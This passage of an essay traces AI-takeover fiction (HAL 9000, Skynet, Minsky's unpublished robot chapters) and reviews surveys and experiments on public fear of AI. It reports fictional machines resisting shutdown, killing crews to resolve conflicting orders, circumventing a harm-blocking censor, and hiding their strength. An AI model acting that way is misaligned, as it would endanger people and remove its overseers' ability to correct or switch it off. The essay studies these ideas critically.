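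*Computer Gaming World* named it adventure game of the year, but Joe Pearce of the Dreamers Guild, the studio that programmed it, remembered "only a modest seller". The studio and the game's publisher both closed, and for years nobody could legally sell the game. Nightdive Studios recovered the rights and reissued it in 2013. Another publisher, DotEmu, brought it to phones in 2016, and Nightdive released it for PlayStation, Xbox and Nintendo Switch on 27 March 2025. Nightdive presumably expected buyers when it converted a thirty-year-old game for new consoles, so the story still has a following, though not necessarily a large one.

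### Hogan's novel as a manga

Hogan's novel has returned to print in English, most recently in Baen's 2015 volume *Cyber Rogues*, which pairs it with *Realtime Interrupt*. It also found readers in Japan, where Hogan's books were a hit with science fiction fans, according to Anime News Network's *J.P. Hogan's Thrice Upon a Time Gets Manga by 2001 Nights' Hoshino* (2012). Those fans included members of Studio Nue, who later created the animated series *The Super Dimension Fortress Macross*.

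The artist Yukinobu Hoshino adapted Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* into a manga, or Japanese comic. It ran in 24 chapters from April 1993 to April 1994, according to the fan database page aniSearch's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow (1993)*, and the publisher Kodansha collected it in two volumes. The American publisher Dark Horse published an English version in thirteen parts from 1997. Dark Horse's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow #9 (of 13)* credits both Hogan and Hoshino as creators. Hoshino adapted two more of Hogan's novels after Hogan's death.

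Dark Horse reissued the manga in 2006 as a single 576-page book. The reviewer in CBR's *Manga In Minutes*, a column for people who follow manga closely, had missed it until reading about it in a memorial article for Toren Smith, one of its translators.

### HAL 9000

Stanley Kubrick directed *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and wrote it with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. In the film, the computer HAL 9000 runs the spaceship Discovery One on its way to Jupiter. HAL speaks in a soft, calm voice, plays chess with the crew and seems dependable until he reports a fault in the ship's antenna that the astronauts cannot find. Frank Poole and David Bowman shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting him, but HAL reads their lips through the window.

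HAL uses a pod to kill Poole outside the ship. When Bowman goes after the body, HAL turns off the hibernating crew members' life support and refuses to let Bowman back in, saying the mission is too important for Bowman to put at risk. Bowman forces his way in through an emergency airlock and pulls out HAL's memory modules one at a time, while HAL's mind fails and he sings "Daisy Bell".

The film leaves HAL's reasons unclear. Clarke's novel of the same year explains them, and in his sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), HAL's designer, Dr. Chandra, explains them at greater length. HAL's basic purpose is to process and report information accurately. Officials on Earth have also ordered him to hide from Bowman and Poole the mission's true purpose, which is to investigate an alien object. If they ask about it, he must either tell them and break the secrecy order, or lie and fail in his basic purpose.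 If the crew are dead, he can obey both instructions because he has nobody left to deceive.

Neither instruction mentions keeping the crew alive, so HAL has a misspecified objective, much as TITAN does on the Moon. Asimov's Speedy also receives conflicting instructions but only circles a pool, whereas HAL tries to end his conflict by killing the crew, whose presence causes it. Chandra's explanation mostly blames the officials who gave the orders. People who have seen only the 1968 film are more likely to remember a trusted machine that began killing for no stated reason. The American Film Institute ranks HAL thirteenth among the greatest film villains.

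*2001: A Space Odyssey* has a documented link to Asimov. In the earliest draft, the computer was a robot named Socrates. During a demonstration, its designer orders it to turn off the oxygen to two hibernating people, and Socrates refuses, citing Asimov's First Law. In the finished film, HAL kills three hibernating astronauts by shutting off their life support.

No comparable record links HAL to Hamilton, Williamson or Ellison. Kubrick began filming *2001: A Space Odyssey* in December 1965, more than a year before Ellison's story appeared. Hogan's dislike of the film's ending led to the bet that started him writing.

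### Skynet and *The Terminator*

In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet, the computer that causes the disaster, never appears on screen. Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029, describes it in a short speech. It was a new defence network that controlled weapons, and people trusted it to run everything. It became intelligent, judged all people, not just the enemy, to be a threat, and started a nuclear war to exterminate them. When the survivors are close to winning, Skynet sends a Terminator, a robot covered in living flesh, back to 1984 to kill Sarah Connor before she can give birth to their leader. Reese follows to protect her.

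Skynet's motive is self-preservation, and the film gives no sign that it enjoys killing. *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) makes this clearer, because Skynet launches its missiles after its operators panic and try to switch it off. In the first film, the loss of control gets only a few lines of dialogue, and most of the rest is a chase. The lasting image is therefore a metal skeleton with red eyes, although the dangerous decision was to trust a defence network to run nuclear weapons.

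The film was a surprise success in cinemas and one of the most popular rental videos of 1985, according to EBSCO's *The Terminator (film)*. Five more films and two television series followed. Cameron now presents the original as a warning about AI. He said "I warned you guys in 1984!", according to PC Gamer's *Terminator creator James Cameron says AI isn't going to take over Hollywood*.

### Ellison's claim against the film

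Ellison's complaint about *The Terminator* concerned "Soldier", not AM. He wrote "Soldier" as an episode of the television series *The Outer Limits* in 1964, basing it on one of his own short stories. Den of Geek's *Did The Terminator Rip Off an Obscure 1960s TV Show?* compares the plots. In "Soldier", which has no rebellious computer, an energy weapon throws a soldier named Qarlo from a war in the distant future into 1964, where a language expert takes him into his home. An enemy soldier follows Qarlo through time, and they kill each other.

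Ellison reportedly said that the first three minutes of the two works were "not only similar but exact". Den of Geek finds the openings very close but sees little in common after that. The film's opening on a future battlefield may have been a later idea. *Terminator*, Cameron's treatment for the screenplay (1982), opens in a present-day Los Angeles schoolyard at night, with a sudden wind and a flash of purple light. This doesn't settle where he got the battlefield from.

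Ellison had other evidence, but much of it was second-hand. A friend told him that Cameron had admitted to having "ripped off a couple of Harlan Ellison stories". Ellison also said that Cameron had named *The Outer Limits* as a source in an interview with the magazine *Starlog*. According to SFFaudio's *3 Philip K. Dick stories that could have inspired THE TERMINATOR* (2015), the article *Starlog* printed in December 1984 mentions neither the series nor Ellison. Cameron may have made the remark in a part of the interview that the magazine left out. The SFFaudio article also proposes three Dick stories as possible sources, which shows how easy it is to find resemblances to the film.

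Ellison's lawyers contacted Hemdale, which produced *The Terminator*, and Orion, which distributed it, and the companies settled. Many accounts, including the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on the film, call this a lawsuit. The Los Angeles Times' *IT'S MINE* (1991) also reported that Ellison had sued and won, but the newspaper later corrected this to say that the two sides had settled before anyone filed a suit. Ellison told the paper that the agreement was five years old, which dates it to about 1986.

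The amount is uncertain. Ellison put it at about $65,000, according to *A History of Plagiarism Claims Against James Cameron*, while Den of Geek gives a range of $75,000 to $400,000. Later copies of the film also acknowledge "the works of Harlan Ellison".

Cameron has called the claim "a nuisance suit that could easily have been fought" and Ellison a "parasite". By his account, Hemdale was willing to go to court but would have sued him for the money if it lost, and he had no money at the time. Film companies sometimes pay to avoid a trial they might win, so the settlement doesn't show whether Cameron copied anything, and neither does his account.

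The accounts of Ellison's claim over *The Terminator* all point to "Soldier", an episode of *The Outer Limits*. Some, including Electric Literature's *Was 1984’s The Terminator a Harlan Ellison Rip-Off?*, add another episode, "Demon with a Glass Hand", but Ellison said that the film took nothing from that one. The acknowledgement may have encouraged the mistaken belief that the claim concerned "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", because it doesn't name any of his works and his most famous computer, the one in that story, is a war machine that exterminates humanity.

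Cameron could still have had AM in mind, since he grew up reading Ellison. But Skynet is at least as close to Jones's Colossus, another defence computer, which reached cinemas in 1970. Without a statement from Cameron, the resemblance between AM and Skynet is not enough to show that one influenced the other.

### Which works reached a mass audience

| Earlier work | Later work | Evidence of influence |
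|---|---|---|
| "With Folded Hands ..." | *Dimension X* play (1950) | Documented: adaptation under the same title |
| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" | Computer game (1995) | Documented: Ellison co-wrote it |
| *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* | Hoshino's manga (1993–94) | Documented: shared credit with Hogan |
| Asimov's First Law | Early draft of *2001* | Documented: the draft cites the law |
| "Soldier" | *The Terminator* (1984) | Disputed: a credit that Cameron opposed |
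| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" | Skynet | Resemblance only |

Williamson's story is the most likely of the four to have reached a mass audience, because NBC broadcast it across the United States. But a single evening's broadcast to an unknown number of listeners is weak evidence that the public remembered it. Ellison's story has had the most new versions in recent years and may be the best known of the four today, although its game sold modestly when it was new. Hogan's novel reached comics readers in two languages, most of whom probably liked science fiction already. "The Metal Giants" seems never to have been adapted, and its audience remained magazine readers and collectors.

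None of the four can be shown to have reached an audience comparable to those of *2001* or *The Terminator*. People who don't read science fiction are far more likely to have come across HAL or a Terminator than the humanoids. Neither film shows a machine that takes away people's freedom by looking after them too well.

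## What surveys and experiments show about fiction and fear of AI

The films featuring HAL 9000 and the Terminator reached far more people than Williamson's humanoids did, but that doesn't prove that either film changed what people expect of AI. Films about rebellious machines may lead people to think that AI will escape control. People who already believe this may also choose such films. Some anxious people may be drawn both to frightening films and to pessimism about AI.

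A survey showing that keen viewers are more afraid can't separate these explanations. Suppose that half of 1,000 people are worriers. Eighty per cent of the worriers and 20 per cent of the others expect AI to escape control, and films don't change anyone's expectations. But worriers like frightening films, so 60 per cent of them have seen many, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The 400 keen viewers then include 300 worriers, and 65 per cent of the keen viewers expect AI to escape control, compared with 40 per cent of the other 600 people. A researcher would find a gap of 25 percentage points even though the films had no effect.

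In a randomised experiment, the researcher randomly chooses who watches the film, so each group of 500 would contain about 250 worriers. If the film had no effect, about half of each group would expect AI to escape control, and the gap would disappear. If a clear gap remained, the film would be the likely cause.

The influence of famous stories is hard to test in experiments because nearly every participant already knows roughly what a Terminator is. Researchers can measure only the effect of one more film on people who have absorbed the idea over many years. That effect could be close to zero even if the earlier exposure had shaped their views.

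### What the stories and newspapers contain

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study ideas about AI at the University of Cambridge, sorted the themes of some 300 fictional and nonfictional works into four pairs in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). Each pair joins a hope to a parallel fear:

- AI may let people live much longer (immortality), but they may lose their identity (inhumanity).
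- It may free people from work (ease), but make them redundant (obsolescence).
- It may fulfil people's desires (gratification), but leave them with no need for each other (alienation).
- It may give people power over others (dominance), but then turn against them (uprising).

The pairs fit the older stories well. Ellison's governments want dominance and get an uprising. Williamson's humanoids offer ease but make everyone redundant, and Cave and Dihal cite his story "With Folded Hands ...". However, classifying what writers have imagined doesn't show how many people read the works or believed them.

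In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) used newspaper coverage as a stand-in for public opinion. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" from more than three million *New York Times* articles published between January 1986 and May 2016. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated its optimism and marked any listed hopes or concerns it mentioned. Optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. But the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled after the 1980s.

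That increase is based on only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, or fewer than eight a year. Because many of the concerns were rare, Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if just one of the three workers had marked it. When they checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about one in five of the selected paragraphs did not belong. At the same error rate, about 44 of the 231 mentions would be mistakes. Such mistakes would not create a rising trend unless the workers made them more often with recent articles. Fast and Horvitz also found a similar pattern in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, which makes the increase more believable.

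The definitions already drew on fiction. Their examples of loss of control were Skynet and *Ex Machina*, a 2014 film about a robot that escapes from her maker. A worker with those examples in mind might overlook a paragraph about people who could no longer manage without a machine.

Their figures give little support to the idea that fiction drove the increase. The newspaper's keywords linked AI with science fiction most strongly in the early 1990s, but coverage of AI rose steeply only from late 2009, after advances in machine learning and a front-page report on a meeting where computer scientists discussed AI's long-term effects. Films may still have influenced the fears expressed in the newspaper, but news events fit this timing better.

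*Weaponized AI Narratives* (August 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, compares the risks in stories about weaponised AI with the technical features of existing autonomous weapons. The comparison helps judge how realistic the stories are, but it doesn't establish how they affect audiences.

### What people mention when researchers ask

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal turned the eight hopes and fears into short statements for a survey of 1,078 people, weighting the answers to represent the UK population. Only the 85 per cent who had heard of AI rated the statements. They scored each one from 1 to 10 for how they felt about it and how likely they thought it was to come true. The table counts scores of 8 to 10 as excited or likely and scores of 1 to 3 as concerned.

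| Statement about | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Dominance | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |
| Gratification | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Immortality | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |

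The statement used to represent uprising was "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us". The 30 per cent who thought it likely were not necessarily expecting a revolt, because the statement doesn't mention hostility and a computer could be more powerful than people and still obey them.

More people had heard of obsolescence, and more were concerned about it. The obsolescence statement warned that people might become "over reliant on machines", which could replace them in jobs, relationships and socialising. This idea is much closer to Forster's underground city and Williamson's Two Rivers than to *The Terminator*. But respondents could have got it from ordinary working life rather than fiction.

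Only 14 people mentioned fiction in their answers, and every work they named was a film or a television series. Six named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps because its title repeats the words in the survey. Two named *The Terminator*, two *Star Trek*, one *I, Robot* and one *Star Wars*.

Cave and colleagues found that 39 per cent of people from poorer and less educated households had heard of the idea of an AI uprising, compared with 47 per cent of the better-off. This surprised the researchers, who had expected tabloid readers to know the idea well because British tabloids often put a picture of the Terminator beside even harmless news about AI. If tabloid pictures were the main way the idea spread, people from poorer and less educated households would probably have been more likely to know it.

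Fiction comes up far more often in a long conversation. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23 and studying non-technical subjects. They interviewed 30 in 2021–22, before ChatGPT appeared, and another 30 in 2024–25, after it had. Each student imagined a very bad future with AI and a very good one, and separately described the future they expected.

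Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without being asked about it. About a third used a title instead of a description, and one summed up the bad future as "Like the Matrix!" Many thought of *The Terminator* first. Eight students said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had referred to it.

Only 15 of the students liked science fiction, so at least 35 of the 45 who didn't must have mentioned it. One student had never seen *The Terminator* but still felt that it had influenced him. People who dislike the genre pick up its plots from jokes, pictures and friends. Knowledge of takeover plots therefore can't come only from fearful people seeking out frightening films, although the fear itself still might.

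Most of the students didn't expect the plots to come true. Two thought science fiction highly realistic, six thought it entirely unrealistic, and the most common view was that it greatly exaggerates real problems. They tended to place the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few found the films so negative that they became more hopeful about AI.

The students had more trouble imagining good futures. They described better healthcare, smart homes and robots that wash the dishes, usually briefly and without mentioning any change in how society works. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it to the shortage of hopeful stories about AI. That is plausible, but disasters may also be easier to describe than a good life, whatever films people have seen. The students were a small group of educated young people in one city, so the percentages from these interviews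 shouldn't be applied to the public.

### Films and "killer robots"

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, tested the influence of films more directly in 2018. As they explain in Good Authority, a political science website, they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can attack without a person deciding to kill. They varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots". They also asked everyone which of a list of popular films and series they had seen. Half the sample answered this before giving their opinions on the weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half afterwards.

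Neither the label nor the order of the questions made a significant difference across the whole sample. But people who had seen many of the films were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first.

The link between viewing and opposition is a correlation, since Young and Carpenter could not control which films people had seen. The effect of the order is better evidence, because they did control the order. Reminding keen viewers of the films appears to have strengthened their opposition. This suggests the films were part of how these viewers thought about the weapons, but it doesn't show that their opposition originally came from the films.

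The experiment found no significant effect on everyone else, which makes a large general effect unlikely but can't rule out a small one. If opinion is divided about evenly, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 6 percentage points between two groups of 500. An effect of 3 or 4 points could therefore have gone undetected, and among all American adults that would amount to several million people.

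Carpenter had reached a similar conclusion about the label from an earlier survey, in which support for a campaign to ban the weapons didn't depend on whether the question called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". She argued that campaigners were channelling a fear people already had. In the 2018 survey, few people gave science fiction as a reason when explaining their fear in their own words. They gave philosophical, moral and tactical reasons, which people can hold without having seen any film.

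Other surveys also find that people who watch more science fiction differ in their attitudes to AI. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) used a nationally representative American panel to examine science fiction viewing alongside news and conversation. Examining all three together is useful because science fiction fans may also read more about technology. People who followed technology news were more likely to describe AI as social progress, but also more likely to describe it as a Pandora's box.

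Researchers are still publishing correlations. *Shaping Machines in Our Image* (2026) reports a survey of 151 computer science and humanities students at one Indian university about science fiction cinema and AI, and recommends following people over time to study cause and effect. Pintér (2026) reviewed the wider literature and concluded that science fiction gives people a frame of reference for AI, but that its effect on them is "not linear" and depends heavily on context.

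Psychologists have also tested whole films. In one experiment, people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role understood such robots more clearly afterward than people who watched another film. Clearer understanding is not the same as fear, and a viewer who learns from a film what a robot might do could become more willing to have one at home.

### Fear of AI since ChatGPT

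People feared AI well before they could talk to it. *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (Robohub, 2016) reports a British Science Association survey in which 36 per cent of the British public believed that AI's development "poses a threat to the long term survival of humanity". Sixty per cent expected robots and AI to reduce the number of jobs within ten years.

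After ChatGPT's public release in late 2022, the third wave of the UK government's survey *Public attitudes to data and AI* found that a third of the public used chatbots at least once a month. People said they understood AI better than before, but a growing share expected it to do society more harm than good. In the United States, *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* compared opinion in 2024 and 2025 and found that it had not improved as more people started using AI products. Americans were most concerned that AI would have unintended consequences.

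*Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, March 2026) describes an online study whose participants were mostly optimistic and tended to reject extreme negative views of AI. People who were lonely or scored high on neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood, were less favourable. Temperament is therefore associated with opinions about AI, as in the invented example, and a study of films that ignored temperament could mistake its effect for that of the films.

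In Britain, a King's College London survey described in ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* found that one in five people thought AI would lead to civil unrest. Two-thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies, even if it slowed development. Much of the worry was about jobs, especially for young people starting work.

None of these answers measures fear of losing control of AI. A threat to human survival could come from a dictator whose AI does exactly as he orders, and someone who expects to lose her job to AI may assume that her employer will fully control it. The questions also differ too much to show a trend, so comparing 36 per cent in 2016 with one in five in a later poll would be meaningless. Pollsters might usefully ask every year, in the same words, whether people will always be able to switch off the most advanced AI systems.

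The growth in pessimism after 2022 probably comes more from AI products and news than from stories. *The Terminator* had been available for almost forty years by then, so it can't easily explain a sudden change. The Budapest interviews fit this view. Vicsek and Pinter found that the later group of students relied less on science fiction and more on their own use of AI, and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Some students thought ChatGPT made the films look less far-fetched, while others thought it showed how much they exaggerated. The two groups contained different students, so the comparison can't show that any one student's views changed.

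Using a chatbot doesn't necessarily change a person's view of AI in general. In April 2023, when many people had never tried one, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues had 110 people chat briefly with a chatbot and compared them with 110 who did not. As their paper's title indicates, *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, the conversation did not shift feelings about AI as a whole. Groups of this size are too small to reveal a modest change, and a few minutes of chat may have little in common with daily use at work.

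Americans' concern about AI also varies with factors not directly connected to stories. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, linked it to experience with chatbots, trust in science, gender, and whether people prefer caution or unrestricted innovation. Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, in *Suspicious of AI?*, found that how threatening people find AI depends partly on how autonomous they think it is. People could get that impression from a product that acts on its own or from a film.

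Factual argument can also raise fear quickly, without images of killer robots. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) presents a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk about existential risk, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. The median estimate of that risk, if people develop advanced AI unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent by the end of the event. People who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less. The audience had chosen to attend and had just heard a speaker make the case, so their answers are weak evidence of how the public would respond or how long the change lasted.

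Researchers can't neatly separate public fear of AI caused by news from fear caused by fiction, because journalists mix the two. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, says of the first coverage of its work that "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". Readers saw a film monster beside a technical argument, so if they became more afraid, no survey could show which was responsible.

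### Whether takeover stories distract from present harms

Some critics worry more about wasted attention than about exaggerated fear. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi urged people to "stop worrying about sci-fi scenarios" and concentrate on AI's actual challenges. An article in The Wire Science invokes Skynet and questions AI companies' motives, arguing that discussing a hypothetical disaster would be much cheaper for them than dealing with the harm their products already do.

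This criticism depends on concern about one danger reducing concern about another. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Some participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Participants were more concerned about these present harms than about existential risk.

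*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, accepts the finding but attacks Hoes for calling existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced the finding. The post also treats the phrase as a reason to trust the result, since it suggests that any bias she had would have favored the opposite result.

The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, because they were large and assigned headlines to participants at random. But participants could worry about everything at once, while editors have limited front-page space and politicians have limited parliamentary time. Editors and politicians may therefore have to choose even if the public doesn't, and an experiment on individual worries can't show how they choose. The headlines were also brief and factual in form, and a two-hour film about a machine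 uprising might hold people's attention differently.

The Budapest interviews give the critics some support. The students' bad futures often featured conscious machines and collapsing civilisations, and before ChatGPT's release they said relatively little about bias or misinformation. But Vicsek and Pinter had asked them to imagine a very bad future decades away, which invites such answers, so the students weren't necessarily ignoring more immediate concerns such as their own job prospects.

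Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) raise a different difficulty for the critics. They argue that campaigns based on human extinction have not mobilised people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and see no link to their own lives. Concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. The team works partly for organisations that want more public engagement with AI, so it has a practical interest in which messages succeed. If they are right, talk of extinction does not hold the public's attention long enough to distract it from other issues for long.

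Fiction may do more damage by making a real danger easy to dismiss. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may reject a serious concern because it resembles a film plot. Someone who hears that an AI system might resist being switched off may think of HAL and stop listening. The stories would then lower concern about loss of control, whereas most critics fear that they raise it. The suggestion comes from interviews and still needs to be tested in an experiment. Researchers could give two groups the same technical warning, add a picture of the Terminator for one group, and compare how seriously each group takes it.

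### Williamson, Ellison and Hogan

None of these studies isolates the effect of a story by Williamson, Ellison or Hogan. Almost all the works that survey respondents and students named were films or television series.

Research on the genre suggests that the three men's direct effect on the public is very small. Young and Carpenter found no clear effect of famous films except among keen viewers, and far fewer people have read "With Folded Hands ..." than have seen *The Terminator*. Devoted science fiction readers may be different, because if keen film viewers draw on what they have watched, keen readers probably draw on what they have read. Some of those readers grow up to make films or build computers.

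An indirect effect is possible but hard to trace. One Budapest student described a future in which robots do everything and people, no longer useful, sit at home all day "like in WALL-E", the 2008 Pixar film. Williamson's story ends in nearly the same way, but the student referred to the film. The remark shows at most that the public is familiar with the idea and that people seem to have got it from a film. A similar remark about a vengeful war computer would be even weaker evidence of Ellison's influence, because so many films contain one. The themes Vicsek and Pinter list for the students' bad futures include uprising, dictatorship and alienation, but not Hogan's particular contribution, a system that misreads an ordinary request.

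An experiment on a single story would be feasible. PsyPost's *Science fiction may help foster a sense of global solidarity* describes two experiments on another subject, with nearly 1,000 participants in total. Each participant was randomly assigned to read a science fiction story, a realistic story on the same theme, or nothing. A test of Williamson's story could use a realistic story about a nurse who won't let a healthy patient out of bed. If the two groups of readers became equally wary of overprotection, the robots would have added nothing to the theme's effect.

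Researchers could also question people before and after they read, as in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), an experiment on whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views. This would show how much each reader's views had changed, and another survey a month later would show whether the change had lasted. The researchers would need to ask whether a machine should ever overrule a person for that person's own good, because a question about computers becoming "more powerful than us" would not address the story's main concern.

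The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. Researchers would need about 5,000 people in each group to reduce the range of chance differences from 6 percentage points to 2, and all of them would have to finish the reading. Ellison's story takes less than an hour to read, but few volunteers would finish Hogan's novel.

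## How AI researchers have used the stories, and whether fiction counts as evidence

Surveys of the general public can easily miss a small group of unusually influential readers, the mathematicians and engineers who built early computers and wrote the first technical warnings about them. Several of them cited fiction in print, and their citations show whether a story gave them an idea or only helped them explain one they already had.

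### From Turing to Vinge

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, cited Samuel Butler in a 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". He argued that once machines could think, they would soon overtake people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'". Turing used Butler's novel to illustrate the outcome but gave his own reasons for expecting it. Historians disagree about how far Turing was joking, and it is also unclear how far Butler was.

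Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had firmer evidence. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he reported that checkers programs could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. This gave him a real counterexample to the argument many people had used to dismiss Butler's prediction, that nothing comes out of a machine except what its makers put in.

Wiener then turned to tales in which magic grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns. Wiener pointed out that the boy might have drowned if he had needed to look up the spell to stop the broom. The tales illustrate two dangers, a badly worded wish and a process too fast to interrupt, and Wiener warned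 about machines that combine them. If people can't intervene once such a machine has started, he argued, its purpose must be the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener also gives an industrial example, so his argument doesn't depend on magic. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned he should have stopped it six months earlier. Williamson's humanoids would have illustrated both dangers at once, but Wiener chose tales readers of *Science* already knew.

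Two years later the mathematician Marcia Ascher surveyed stories about computers for a trade magazine in *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* (Ascher, 1962). She gave literal obedience its own heading. In one of her examples, a railway falls into confusion because somebody left a seemingly minor detail out of the program that schedules its trains. She thought mistakes in analysing a problem would cause more trouble than mistakes in typing an instruction, especially when the problem involved people.

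Ascher also discussed Hamilton's "The Metal Giants". Though a careful reader, she stated as fact that the brain's giants "are to take over the world". In the story, this is only a frightened guess by Detmold, the brain's inventor.

The British mathematician I. J. Good came closest to crediting science fiction with an idea. In a 1965 paper he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In the passage quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post critical of the paper, he found it curious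 that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added that the genre was sometimes worth taking seriously. He still argued for the explosion from his definition, so readers can check the reasoning without knowing any science fiction.

Researchers also influenced filmmakers. According to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, Stanley Kubrick consulted Good, and Marvin Minsky of MIT advised Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*. When later researchers mention HAL, they are drawing partly on ideas from their own field.

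In the 1993 essay *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction novelist, praised Good's account of the runaway process but complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Vinge's evidence from fiction is unusual because it concerns what authors could not write. He thought science fiction writers had perhaps been the first to feel the effect of such machines, since those who tried to describe the far future in detail were finding it harder to see past the machines' arrival.

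### Minsky's robot and the off switch

Minsky went further than the others and co-wrote a novel, *The Turing Option* (1992), with the science fiction writer Harry Harrison. Harrison had liked Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* and suggested a novel could take its ideas to more people. He drafted the action, and Minsky supplied the technical material. Minsky (1992) also wrote two chapters, omitted from the published book, that explain precisely how a machine might come to resist its makers.

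In these chapters, a programmer named Brian is working on his robot, Robin, when it offers to play chess with his companion Ben. The robot gets stuck planning its move. A part of its program that monitors the rest detects that play has stopped and sets a new top-level goal of letting nothing interfere with the game. When Brian reaches for the off switch, the robot pushes him away and cuts his arm. His second attempt succeeds only because the robot is so busy writing programs to defend itself that it can hardly move. The robot resists because it can't play chess while it is switched off, although nobody has given it an instinct for survival.

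Brian then tries a version of Asimov's First Law by adding a censor that blocks any action likely to injure someone. The censor stops the robot from protecting the switch with a high-voltage wire, so the robot first welds a metal plate over the switch. The censor no longer classifies the covered switch as dangerous, so the robot can attach the wire.

Brian improves the censor by letting it use the robot's full powers of reasoning. It can now foresee accidents as well as attacks, so it has to prevent both. The robot blunts the tools, cuts the electrical cables into short pieces and welds every hard object in the laboratory into one mass, because somebody might use one as a club. Finally, the robot is told to avoid causing mental pain too. It refuses to report what it has discovered about a robbery in case the news is disappointing, then erases all its files because it can't prove that any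 of them is harmless. Brian concludes that "Simple commandments just don't work" once machines are this clever.

Minsky credited Asimov as a source. He wanted to show Asimov the drafts because they dealt with problems Asimov had explored, but Asimov was too ill. Each repair that Brian makes fixes the last fault but causes another, which adds to Asimov's robot stories, where an expert usually finds the one error that explains everything.

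### Who cites Williamson, Ellison and Hogan

The best single record of who cites what is a timeline by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with AI risk. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, published under his username (lukeprog, 2012), lists the new ideas about catastrophic AI that he had found from the years up to 1993. Four of the thirteen dated entries credit a work of fiction.

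| Work | Idea the timeline credits to it |
|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | Robots could destroy humanity |
| "With Folded Hands ..." | Human values are complex, and a machine may fulfil a goal in a way its makers never wanted |
| *Colossus* | An arms race could speed up a machine takeover |
| *The Adolescence of P1* (Thomas J. Ryan, 1977) | A program could seek survival and resources as steps towards other goals, and hide its strength until it was ready to act |

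Williamson gets the most generous treatment in the timeline, which links his humanoids to "perverse instantiation", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a machine satisfying the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose. Bostrom's term and the other modern ideas in the entry came more than half a century after the story. The entry shows that Williamson described the problem early, but not that anyone learned it from him.

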